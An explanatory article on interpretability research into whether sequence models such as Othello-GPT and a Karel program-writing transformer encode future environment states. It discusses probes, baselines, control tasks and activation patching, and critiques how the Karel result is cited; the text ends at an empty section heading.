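# Do sequence models encode future states of their environment? The experiments and how to read them

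## What it means for a model to encode a future state

A sequence model is a computer program that takes in a series of items, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Tokens may be pieces of words, moves in a board game or commands to a robot. Programmers train the model rather than writing its prediction rules by hand. They start with a large network of simple arithmetic operations whose settings are random, feed it millions of sequences, and keep adjusting the settings so that the correct next token gets a higher probability. The language models behind chatbots are built this way, as are many systems that play games or steer machines.

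Most current sequence models are transformers, networks that process a sequence in layers. At each position, a layer takes the list of numbers that the layer below computed there, combines it with numbers from earlier positions, and passes on an updated list. The last layer turns its list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the list at one position and one layer a hidden state, or activation. It may contain hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers.

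Sequences are usually about some environment. A list of moves is about a board, and a stream of robot commands is about the scene in front of a camera. The environment state is the configuration of that environment at one step. Training scores only the predicted token, so it does not require the model to represent this state. Researchers can still often recover the current environment state from the model's hidden states, and in several experiments they have recovered information about states some steps ahead. Findings about future states are much harder to interpret than findings about the current one.

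### Reading the present board: Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc and turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. The network has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, and with it a quarter of all possible games.

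The team used probes to test whether the network tracks the board. A probe is a small, separate classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen property from a model's hidden states. Researchers run the finished model on many games, save the hidden state after each move, and pair it with the true board, which an ordinary program can compute. They train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest, without changing the model. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the hidden state and the answer, so it can respond to combinations of numbers that no weighted sum captures.

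Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, only a little better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reached 1.7% at the best layer, against 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained network, so the team concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) examined the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. A linear probe now reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the best linear probe using black and white. The network had encoded the board linearly, and the earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*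 (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) has since extended the finding to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

All of this concerns the current board, which is fully determined by the moves already played. The board three moves later also depends on moves not yet made. In Othello-GPT's random training games, the next move is equally likely to be any legal one, so even a perfect forecaster could offer only probabilities. If the model chooses the moves itself, the future board depends on its own later outputs, and its hidden states might contain information about them. In both cases, the future board looks much like the current one. A move that places one disc and turns over three leaves 60 of the 64 squares unchanged, so a probe for the next board could score about 94% by reading only the current board. The horizon, written k, is the number of steps between the current state and the probed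 one, and copying the current board works best when k is small.

### Why the input sets a ceiling

It is tempting to ask whether a model knows something about the future that its input does not contain. It cannot. Write $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens so far, $h_t$ for a hidden state at step t, and $s_{t+k}$ for the environment state k steps later. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much learning A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Since the network computes $h_t$ from the tokens by a fixed procedure,

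$$I(h_t; s_{t+k}) \le I(x_1, \dots, x_t; s_{t+k}).$$

Anyone who has the tokens and a copy of the network can compute $h_t$, so $h_t$ can't contain any information about the future that the tokens and the network don't already provide. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Different sentences practically always get different vectors, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from its vectors, which together contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The inequality also holds when the model's own outputs shape the future. If the model always emits its most probable token and the environment has no randomness of its own, then the starting input, the environment's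 starting state and the network's settings determine everything that follows.

What the network can change is the effort needed to get the information out. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but only one is of any use to a reader without the key. To capture the difference they use a theory of usable information, which fixes in advance a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a property Y after a reader from this family has seen R is

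$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right],$$

the average penalty that the best reader in the family pays for the probabilities it assigned to the true answers. The usable information is the drop in that uncertainty, $I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow through computation. A network that works out the board from a list of moves creates no new information, but it makes the board usable for a linear reader.

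So a probe for future states tests how the network has organized information that was already available. Researchers disagree about how strong the probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argue that estimating mutual information always calls for the best-performing probe, however complex. They accept that a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about the representation. They advise studying how easily information can be extracted instead, though they knew of no settled way to measure this. That advice seems right for future states, and it means that every result depends on the kind of probe used.

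### The gain over the present

Suppose a marker is either up or down and flips at random on 10% of steps. Predicting that it will stay in its present position is right 90% of the time one step ahead. Two steps ahead, the prediction is right if the marker flips on neither step (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or on both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 82%. A probe that uses the hidden state as well as the present position and scores 85% at two steps beats a coin toss by 35 points, but it beats the prediction from present position by only 3 points out of a possible 18. At horizon k, the present position alone gives an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.8^k)$, or about 66% at five steps. A probe that scored 70% there would have gained about 4 points, more than the probe that scored 85% at two steps. No real gain is possible if the flips are truly random. The input must contain something that predicts them, for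 example because the model's own upcoming actions cause them.

The current-state baseline is the accuracy with which one can predict a future state from the true present state alone. Comparing a probe with this baseline can considerably change how we interpret its result. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studies a model that writes small programs for a robot on a grid. The paper's probes scored below the baseline one step ahead (79.2% against 83.9%) and slightly above it two steps ahead (77.3% against 75.6%).

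A stricter comparison also includes the next action, $a_t$. The model produces that action from its hidden states, so one expects to find it there, and in a world without chance the present state and the action together determine the next state completely. The quantity an experiment should report is therefore the gain from adding the hidden state to a predictor that already has both:

$$G_k = \mathrm{Perf}(s_t, a_t, h_t) - \mathrm{Perf}(s_t, a_t).$$

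Perf is the performance of the best probe of the chosen kind on held-out data. For a probe that can apply the rules of such a world, the gain at k = 1 must be zero. A weaker probe might still show a gain there, because the network has already applied the rules. From k = 2 on, the outcome also depends on later actions, so a gain even for a probe that can apply the rules means that the hidden state carries information about those actions or their results.

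Many experiments use a simpler method. They train one probe on the hidden state and another on the baseline, then subtract the baseline's score from the hidden state's. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can mislead when the hidden state and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. In the marker example, suppose the hidden state records only whether the marker will have changed position two steps from now, and not where it is. If up and down are equally common, a probe on this hidden state alone scores 50%, and subtraction gives minus 32 points. A probe that also receives the present position can be right every time, a gain of 18 points over the baseline. (The probe has to be nonlinear, since no weighted sum can combine "up or down" with "changed or not" correctly.) Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. Subtraction made information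 about parts of speech seem to fade in the later layers. When they gave both probes the plain word vectors, they found that the only information that had faded was what those vectors already supplied.

An unlimited probe can ignore extra information, so the gain can never be negative in theory, but measured gains can be. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with simple word vectors on parts of speech in eleven languages and got negative estimates in six, which they attributed to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. A small negative gain in an experiment on future states likewise reflects the probes and sample sizes, and a small positive gain may too.

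### Readable, computed, used

Even a solid gain supports only the first of three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a probe can extract the future state from the model's hidden state. The second is that the model computed that future state by working forward from the present, through a coming action, to its result. The third is that the model uses it, so that changing the represented future would change the action. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) calls these content, processing and guidance, and insists that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. The paper's own preregistered test on unchosen paths missed its criterion.

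The first claim can hold without the second, because a network can store what usually follows each familiar kind of situation and look it up without stepping through anything. Sion points to successor representations, a reinforcement learning method that stores predictions of which states will follow and supports flexible choices without simulating each path. Research on ordinary language models faces a similar problem in distinguishing pre-caching (computation that serves only a later prediction) from breadcrumbs (features that serve the present prediction and happen to help later ones). Look-ahead, which means choosing the present action by representing later actions or states, requires the third claim as well as the first.

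When a probe reads a future state with high accuracy, five other explanations deserve a hearing:

- The probe does the work: the hidden state holds only a record of the tokens, and the probe has learned from its own training answers how to turn that record into a future state.
- The present resembles the future: the probe reads the current state, which changes little in k steps.
- The input already contains the answer: a reader of the raw tokens, without any model, would do equally well.
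- The chosen action fixes the outcome: the hidden state holds the current state and the next action, and the rest follows from the rules of the environment.
- The information is present but unused: the future state is really there, and nothing the model does depends on it.

The gain defined above controls for the similarity between present and future states. It also controls for the chosen action if the reader is strong enough to apply the rules. The remaining factors need other controls.

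### Controls on the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. Their probes read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while the nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. Although the probes were about equally accurate on the real task, the nonlinear probe could learn almost any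 assignment of tags to words. Shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The objection has some force for grammar but less for future states, where the worry is that the probe has learned the rules of a small world from its own training data. Control tasks remain in regular use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell whether the probe exploited spurious features.

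A related but cruder test, the shuffled-label control, retrains the probe on randomly permuted labels. A full shuffle also destroys harmless regularities that a probe could exploit, such as position in the sequence. Fewer outcomes remain open late in a task, so a probe that detects only how far the task has gone will beat one trained on shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this by shuffling the real labels only among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls. An experiment on future states could use the same control at each prediction horizon.

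Two more baselines change the probe's input. The random-network baseline trains the probe on hidden states from an untrained copy of the model, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. These states still preserve a good deal of information about the tokens, so a probe that does no better on the trained model has found nothing that training added. The input-only baseline gives the probe the raw input. It tests most directly whether the prompt gives the answer away, but the result depends on how capable the probe is. A small probe may fail on raw text that a larger one could solve, in which case its failure shows that the model has made the answer easier to extract, but not how.

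In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks how to interpret a probe accuracy of 87.8%. Interpreting it requires a floor and a ceiling for comparison, and experimenters more often leave out the ceiling. For future states, a natural ceiling is the accuracy of a dedicated model trained from scratch to predict $s_{t+k}$ from the input. Belinkov also notes that a probe finds only properties that somebody thought to look for, as the example of "mine" and "yours" illustrates.

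### From readable to used

Belinkov's main reservation is that probing is correlational. Researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing guarantees that what the probe finds affects what the model does. Two experiments on language show how weak that connection can be.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task because it never varied. Yet a probe could read tense from one network's hidden states with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same design trained on equally many ordinary pairs gave 82.9%. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the network started with random word vectors and trained on ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 61%,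 still above chance. Hidden states could likewise encode future states as a by-product of features that the model needs for something else.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting information about it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. BERT then predicted words from the remaining information. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting them changed word prediction only from 94.0% to 94.2%. As the team points out, this null result covers only the last step of the network.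 BERT may well use phrase boundaries earlier on. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on a property.

There is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the current Othello board. Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until their probe decoded a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per position, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states at each layer. They also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. So the board representation influences the predicted moves, but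 the network also has another way to compute them.

Activation patching is a more general test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers then rerun the Colosseum sentence, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that hidden state was enough to carry the difference. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else, so a single failed patch proves little, and researchers normally repeat the test over many layers and positions.

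Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, put the effect on a scale. Let LD be the log-probability of the answer to the first (clean) input minus that of the answer to the second (corrupted) one. The score is then

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

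Patching replaces a whole hidden state, including everything in it that differs between the two runs. If two games have different present boards, a patch between them may change the next move for reasons unrelated to the future. To test whether a model uses a represented future state, an experimenter needs either two inputs that share a present state and available actions but lead to different outcomes later, or an edit as narrow as the ones on Othello-GPT.

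## A model trained on grid-world programs

The claim that sequence models encode future states of their environment goes back to a small experiment with a simulated robot. Jin and Rinard, at MIT, trained a language model to write short programs for the robot, then probed its hidden states for the effects of operations it had not yet written. As far as they knew, nobody had used probes before to look for the meaning of text that a model had yet to generate. Programs are useful for this because their effects are exact and an ordinary interpreter can compute them. But the future-state result beats a simple baseline only narrowly, and part of the answer can be inferred from the prompt.

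### The robot and its programs

Karel is a teaching language that Stanford developed in the 1970s. Its programs steer a robot around a grid, which is 8 by 8 squares in this experiment. A square can be empty or contain an obstacle, up to ten markers, or the robot, shown as an arrow pointing the way it faces. Jin and Rinard used five operations. `move` advances the robot one square unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it by 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each one is a plain list of operations, and each operation produces exactly one new state.

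Each training example contained five input grids, the five output grids that resulted from running one program on them, and then the program itself. Each grid was written row by row with one token per square, so the ten grids took up 640 tokens before the first operation. The training set contained 500,000 randomly generated programs of six to ten operations. It did not include the grids that the robot passes through between input and output.

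Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters (adjustable settings) on these examples, starting from random values. They then tested it on the grids of 10,000 new programs, each one to ten operations long. For each set of grids, the model wrote a program by always choosing the most probable next operation. A program counted as correct if it turned all five inputs into their outputs. The finished model succeeded 92.4% of the time. For the first half of training, the success rate stayed near 10%, and at one point the model answered every prompt with the same nine `pickMarker` operations. The rate had reached 25% by three quarters of the way through training, and it rose to its final level in the last quarter.

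### Which state the probe predicts

While the model wrote its programs, Jin and Rinard saved its hidden state before each operation and averaged it over all layers to get a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained probes to predict three features of the robot from this list: the direction it faces, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faces an obstacle. Their score, semantic content, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. They used a linear probe and two nonlinear ones, with one and two extra layers.

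The timing needs some care. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state from which the model picks operation i, and $s_i$ for the state of the grids after that operation:

$$\text{op}_i = \text{most probable operation given } h_i, \qquad s_i = \text{exec}(\text{op}_i,\, s_{i-1}).$$

Jin and Rinard call $s_i$ the current state, or offset 0. If the model has written `turnRight` and is about to write `move`, the correct answer at offset 0 is the robot's state after `move`. A probe therefore needs both the effect of the program so far and the next operation. It is not very surprising that the hidden state contains information about the next operation, since the model selects that operation from this hidden state. At offset +1, the correct answer is $s_{i+1}$, which also depends on an operation that the model will select later, from a different hidden state. Counted from the last operation in the text, offsets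 0, +1 and +2 are horizons of one, two and three steps.

At the end of training the scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Predictor | Offset 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Probe with one extra layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Probe with two extra layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline: copy the true state at offset 0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

One step ahead, every probe does worse than the baseline, the best by 4.7 points. Two steps ahead, the two-layer probe beats the baseline by 1.7 points, while the other two still do worse, the linear one by 15.5. The figures come from a single training run, so it is hard to know how much the 1.7-point margin would vary between runs.

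The baseline starts from $s_i$, which already includes the effect of the next operation, so a probe can't beat it merely by reading off what the model is about to write. It is still lenient, because it only copies. Jin and Rinard describe copying as the best possible prediction for someone who knows nothing about the future. That is plausible for random programs, but the model writes programs that solve a task. If the robot faces an obstacle in all five grids, `move` would do nothing and a turn is more likely, so a predictor trained on the model's own programs might well do better than copying.

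### The argument from slow decay

Jin and Rinard argue mainly from how quickly the scores fall. Between offsets 0 and +2, the baseline loses 24.4 points, while the two-layer probe loses 5.0. They reason that if the probe were only decoding the present state and outputting it as the future one, its score should fall about as fast as the baseline's. They conclude that the model encodes information about what it "intends" to write.

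The comparison is uneven because the baseline is given the true present state and starts at 100%, while the probe has to decode that state from the hidden state and starts at only 82.3%. This makes the probe look worse at +1 than it should, and it also means the baseline's accuracy can drop much further than the probe's.

Suppose a probe decodes the present state with a score of 82.3% and uses that reading as its prediction for later steps. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether the robot's state is about to change, it should score roughly 0.823 × 0.839 = 69.0% at +1 and 0.823 × 0.756 = 62.2% at +2, plus a few points for wrong readings that happen to match the later state. The two-layer probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%, well above both figures. The slow decay is therefore evidence against the idea that the probe merely copies an imperfect reading of the present state, unless its mistakes fall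 mostly on states that are about to change.

*Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, used data to make a similar correction. Its programs were shorter, averaging 2.5 operations, and it used a linear probe for facing direction only. Jin and Rinard calculated the best possible rule for predicting a later direction from the true present one. The rule was right 62.2% of the time one step ahead and 40.7% two steps ahead. They then scored the future-state probe only on cases where a probe had decoded the present direction correctly. The future-state probe's accuracy was 68.4% one step ahead and 61.0% two steps ahead, which is 6.2 and 20.3 points higher than the rule's.

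This is better evidence than the 2024 table, which has no such comparison. But cases where the present direction is easy to decode may also be cases where the future direction is easy to guess, for example because the program contains few turns. The baseline figures don't rule this out, because they cover all cases rather than just the easy ones. The model's own programs in this version also averaged only about 1.6 operations, so many were too short to have a state two steps ahead to predict.

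Both corrections suggest that the hidden state contains something beyond the present state that helps to predict later states, but they don't identify what it is. One would expect a plan to produce a score that hardly falls with distance, but any helpful information that stays the same throughout the program should do so too.

### Giving the operations new meanings

Before asking what that information might be, Jin and Rinard had to address the possibility that the hidden state contains only the input grids and a list of the operations written so far, and that the probe has learned to execute those operations. They call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

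Random labels, as in the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, would not test this, because they destroy the way a program's effect builds up from its parts. Jin and Rinard designed a control that preserves it:

1. Keep the hidden states and the programs exactly as the model produced them.
2. Reassign what each operation means.
3. Run the same programs again from the same input grids under the new meanings, which gives new states.
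4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old hidden states, and compare its score with the original probe's.

If the hidden state only records the operations, the new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old probe learned the original ones. If it contains the robot's actual states, the new probe has to convert them into the states that the new meanings would produce, and should do worse. The experiment used two reassignments, "flip" and "adversarial".

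| Operation in the program | Effect under flip | Effect under adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | one square forward, as before | left turn |
| `turnLeft` | right turn | right turn |
| `turnRight` | left turn | one square forward |
| `putMarker` | adds a marker, as before | left turn |
| `pickMarker` | removes a marker, as before | right turn |

Suppose a robot facing north on open ground runs the program `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original meanings, it turns east and ends one square east of its start. Under flip, it turns west and ends one square west. A probe working from the list of operations needs only to learn that `turnRight` now means a left turn, while a probe working from an encoded "one square east, facing east" has to convert it to "one square west, facing west".

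That conversion is not very hard. On open ground, the flipped path mirrors the original across the line the robot initially faces along, which the input grid shows. Only obstacles break the symmetry. For example, if a wall stands directly east of the start, the original program leaves the robot in place, while the flipped one moves it west. A capable probe should therefore lose little under flip, and that is what happened. The table gives the drop in points from the original meanings.

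| Probe | Flip, +1 | Flip, +2 | Adversarial, +1 | Adversarial, +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.9 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| One extra layer | 2.9 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Two extra layers | 1.7 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 11.6 |

Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis because of these drops. They also report that most of the drops grew along with the model's success rate over the second half of training. Their significance tests concern this correlation across snapshots of one model, so they don't show that a 1.6-point drop would recur in a second model. Only the two-layer probe beat the copying baseline. At +2, it scores 75.6% with flipped meanings, a drop about as small as its lead over that baseline.

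The adversarial drops are larger but harder to interpret, because the adversarial future is harder to predict. Under the original meanings, the two marker operations affect none of the three probed features, and only two of the five operations change the robot's direction. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five change it. If all operations were equally common, a guess that the direction would stay the same for one more step would be right 60% of the time under the original meanings and 20% under the adversarial ones. In a follow-up paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard acknowledge that the drop could come from the greater difficulty of the task.

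A separate test checked whether the model had merely memorized states from its training data. Every training program had at least six operations, so the model had never seen an output grid produced by five or fewer. The two-layer probe still read the facing direction correctly in 87 to 89% of cases after one to five operations, about as often as after six. The linear probe's accuracy rose from 51.5% after five operations to 59.9% after six, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign that some recall happens too. The test is good evidence that the model works out states it has never seen, but it covers only offset 0, not the later states.

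Jin and Rinard's "intervention" changed the answers that the probe had to learn, not the model itself. They did not edit hidden states to see whether the model's next operation would change, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's moves. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* (2024), Rinard calls it an open question whether the model uses its internal picture of the grid to solve the task, and says their experiments were not designed to answer it.

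### The answer printed in the prompt

The output grids in the prompt show where the robot will end up, which way it will be facing and whether an obstacle will be in front of it. The model succeeds 92.4% of the time, so for most of its programs, the prompt shows the final state before the model writes the first operation. The model needs this information to choose every operation, including the first, so each hidden state should contain traces of it. The final grid also stays the same throughout the program, so a probe that used it would show slow decay.

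Some of the future states that the probe must predict are final states. A program of n operations has n − 2 states at offset +2, and one of them is the last. If the test programs were evenly spread over lengths from one to ten, and the model reproduced those lengths and was always right, 8 of every 36 states at +2, or 22%, would be printed in the prompt. Suppose someone knew the true present state and copied it as their prediction, but used the printed grid whenever the program was two operations from its end. They would score about 81%, which beats the copying baseline by more than five points, three times the two-layer probe's lead. The estimate assumes that this person can tell when the end is near, which they could often judge from the distance between the present grid and the target.

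The target also makes the intermediate states easier to guess. If the robot is facing north and the target shows it three squares further north, still facing north, almost any reader can fill in the squares between. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example of how much narrowing the possible answers can matter. Their prompts assign words from a pool of 25 to six names, and a probe has to recover the word assigned to one of them. In one model, the probe's accuracy at the last layer was 9.6 times that of guessing from the whole pool, but only 2.3 times that of guessing among the six words in the prompt.

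Reassigning the meanings does not control for the target grids, which still show the outcome under the original meanings. In the example with `turnRight` and `move`, the prompt shows the robot one square east of its start. The original probe can use this position directly, but the flip probe has to mirror it first. The position is of little use under the adversarial meanings, where the robot goes one square north and then turns west. The original probe would therefore have an advantage even if the hidden state contained only a list of operations and a copy of the target.

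Jin and Rinard argue in their follow-up that the control in the earlier paper is not a clean measure of what the model learned, because the prompt includes both the first and the last grid and so reveals information about what the operations originally meant. They do not apply this argument to the future-state scores. Extending it to those scores is a small inference, since the last grid gives more information about future states than about past ones.

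The same inference weakens another piece of evidence. Over the second half of training, the one-layer probe's scores at +1 and +2 rose closely with the model's success rate, which statistically accounted for 88% and 87% of their variation. Jin and Rinard see this as a link between representing future states and writing correct programs. But as the model succeeds more often, more of its programs end in the state that the prompt shows, so a probe that read only the target would also improve in step with the success rate.

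### What happens without the target grids

An appendix to the 2024 paper comes close to testing this. Jin and Rinard replaced every output grid in the prompt with an empty one and probed again. The two-layer probe's score fell from 79.2% to 56.7% at +1 and from 77.3% to 53.9% at +2. The score difference between the original and flipped meanings at these offsets shrank to 0.2 points or less for all three probes. Jin and Rinard attribute the lower scores mainly to the missing outputs.

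However, they also changed the programs. Without a target the model has no task to solve, so they fed it the randomly generated reference programs instead of letting it write its own. Nobody can predict the next operation of a random program, with or without a plan. In another test they kept the output grids and changed only the programs, and the scores also fell, most clearly for present and future states. Both changes probably contributed, and the appendix doesn't show how much of the original score came from the target.

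The state before offset 0 is more informative, because all the operations that produced it are already in the text and later random choices don't affect it. The two-layer probe read this state almost as well without the target grids (82.5%) as with them (85.6%), but without the grids its advantage over the flip probe fell from 1.7 points to 0.1. This fits the suspicion that, for the strongest probe, the advantage of the original meanings came largely from the printed outcome. Under the adversarial meanings, scores were still 7.4 points lower at +1 and 5.1 lower at +2, even though the upcoming operations were random. Jin and Rinard explain that knowing the present state helps to predict the next one, so whatever makes the present harder to read also lowers the scores for the future. An adversarial drop at +1 or +2 is therefore no evidence that the model encodes anything about the future.

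For the follow-up, Jin and Rinard built a better control. They trained a similar model on a million examples and probed it on random programs, with the final grid in the prompt replaced by a copy of the first. They also chose a fairer reassignment, which rotates the meanings of `turnRight`, `turnLeft` and `move` and leaves the marker operations unchanged, so that neither version is harder than the other. The probes still did better with the original meanings. For states after six to ten operations, the lead was about 12 points with the one-layer probe and 15 with the two-layer probe, and for shorter and longer programs it was about 4 and 7. When they swapped only left and right, as in the earlier flip test, the difference was noise around zero. They attribute this to the mirror symmetry and argue that a positive result with one valid reassignment is enough.

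That argument seems right, and it makes the evidence that the model encodes the present state considerably stronger than in the original paper. The follow-up did not probe future states, and its design would not suit them, because removing the target removes both the printed answer and the model's basis for predicting one operation over another.

A test of future states in Karel would have to leave the target grids in the prompt and also give them to the baseline, along with the true present grids and the next operation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a baseline built from the prompt as the control that probing studies most often omit, and warns that without it a probe may show only that the hidden state encodes "the prompt, which encodes the answer".

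A stronger test would use tasks with more than one solution. Suppose the target shows a marker on the square ahead of the robot's starting point, and the robot one square to the left of that marker, facing left. The programs `move`, `putMarker`, `turnLeft`, `move` and `move`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker`, `move` both achieve this. Before the first operation, the current state, the next operation and the target together don't determine which way the robot will face after the second operation. If a probe could predict this from the hidden state, and the model didn't consistently favor one order, the hidden state would contain information about which order the model would later generate. Neither paper reports such a test.

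### How later papers cite the result

Two papers cite Jin and Rinard's finding without mentioning the baseline or the target grids. *LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026), which uses a language model to guide the training of a robot controller, cites them as showing that sequence models "can encode future environment configurations in their latent state". *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) cites them for models that "encode both the current and future semantic state" of grid-world programs.

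Both papers cite the result as background, and their own experiments don't depend on it, but they describe it more strongly than the table supports. The probes predicted three facts about the robot and nothing about the markers, so they did not recover a configuration of the grid. Only one of the three probes beat the baseline of copying the present state, and only at one of the two future offsets. Silva and colleagues cite the result as a reason to expect that linear probes will find future program properties in coding agents, but the linear probe stayed furthest below the baseline. An accurate citation would credit Jin and Rinard with good support for an encoding of the present state, and with a first, suggestive result about later states in a task where the prompt shows the final state.

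## Future words in ordinary language models

Karel programs are artificial, but models of ordinary text raise the same puzzle. At each position, training scores only the model's prediction of the next token, so it is unclear why the hidden state there would contain information about later tokens. Text is convenient for studying this because the future that a probe has to predict is the rest of the document.

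### How later errors shape earlier hidden states

A transformer predicts the next token at every position of a training text, and the training loss is the sum of the errors. The hidden states at position 10 help to predict token 11, but the network also uses them at later positions, such as 11, 12 and 50. It does this through attention, the operation that brings in numbers from earlier positions. If the prediction at position 50 is bad, training can change what the network computes at position 50 or at position 10.

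Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out as a sum. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected error at position j and $\theta_i$ the network's settings as used at position i. The settings are the same everywhere, but the formula treats them as separate copies. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust each setting, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

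The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to improve a later prediction, and only these terms reward pre-caching. Breadcrumbs can arise without them. In a report of a trial, for example, a feature for legal language that helps predict the next word also helps predict the word twenty positions later.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another route, which they call circuit sharing. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, a feature it needs at one position tends to appear at others where it has no use. They measured the three influences in a small Othello model by training it once, then repeating the run exactly and recording how far each part of every update moved the board representation toward its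 final form. For discs whose color made no difference to the legal next moves, the direct influence of the next-token error was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive influences, and circuit sharing had the larger one. So a model can represent parts of the board that don't matter yet, partly because they will matter later and partly because similar squares matter elsewhere.

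### Reading several tokens from one hidden state

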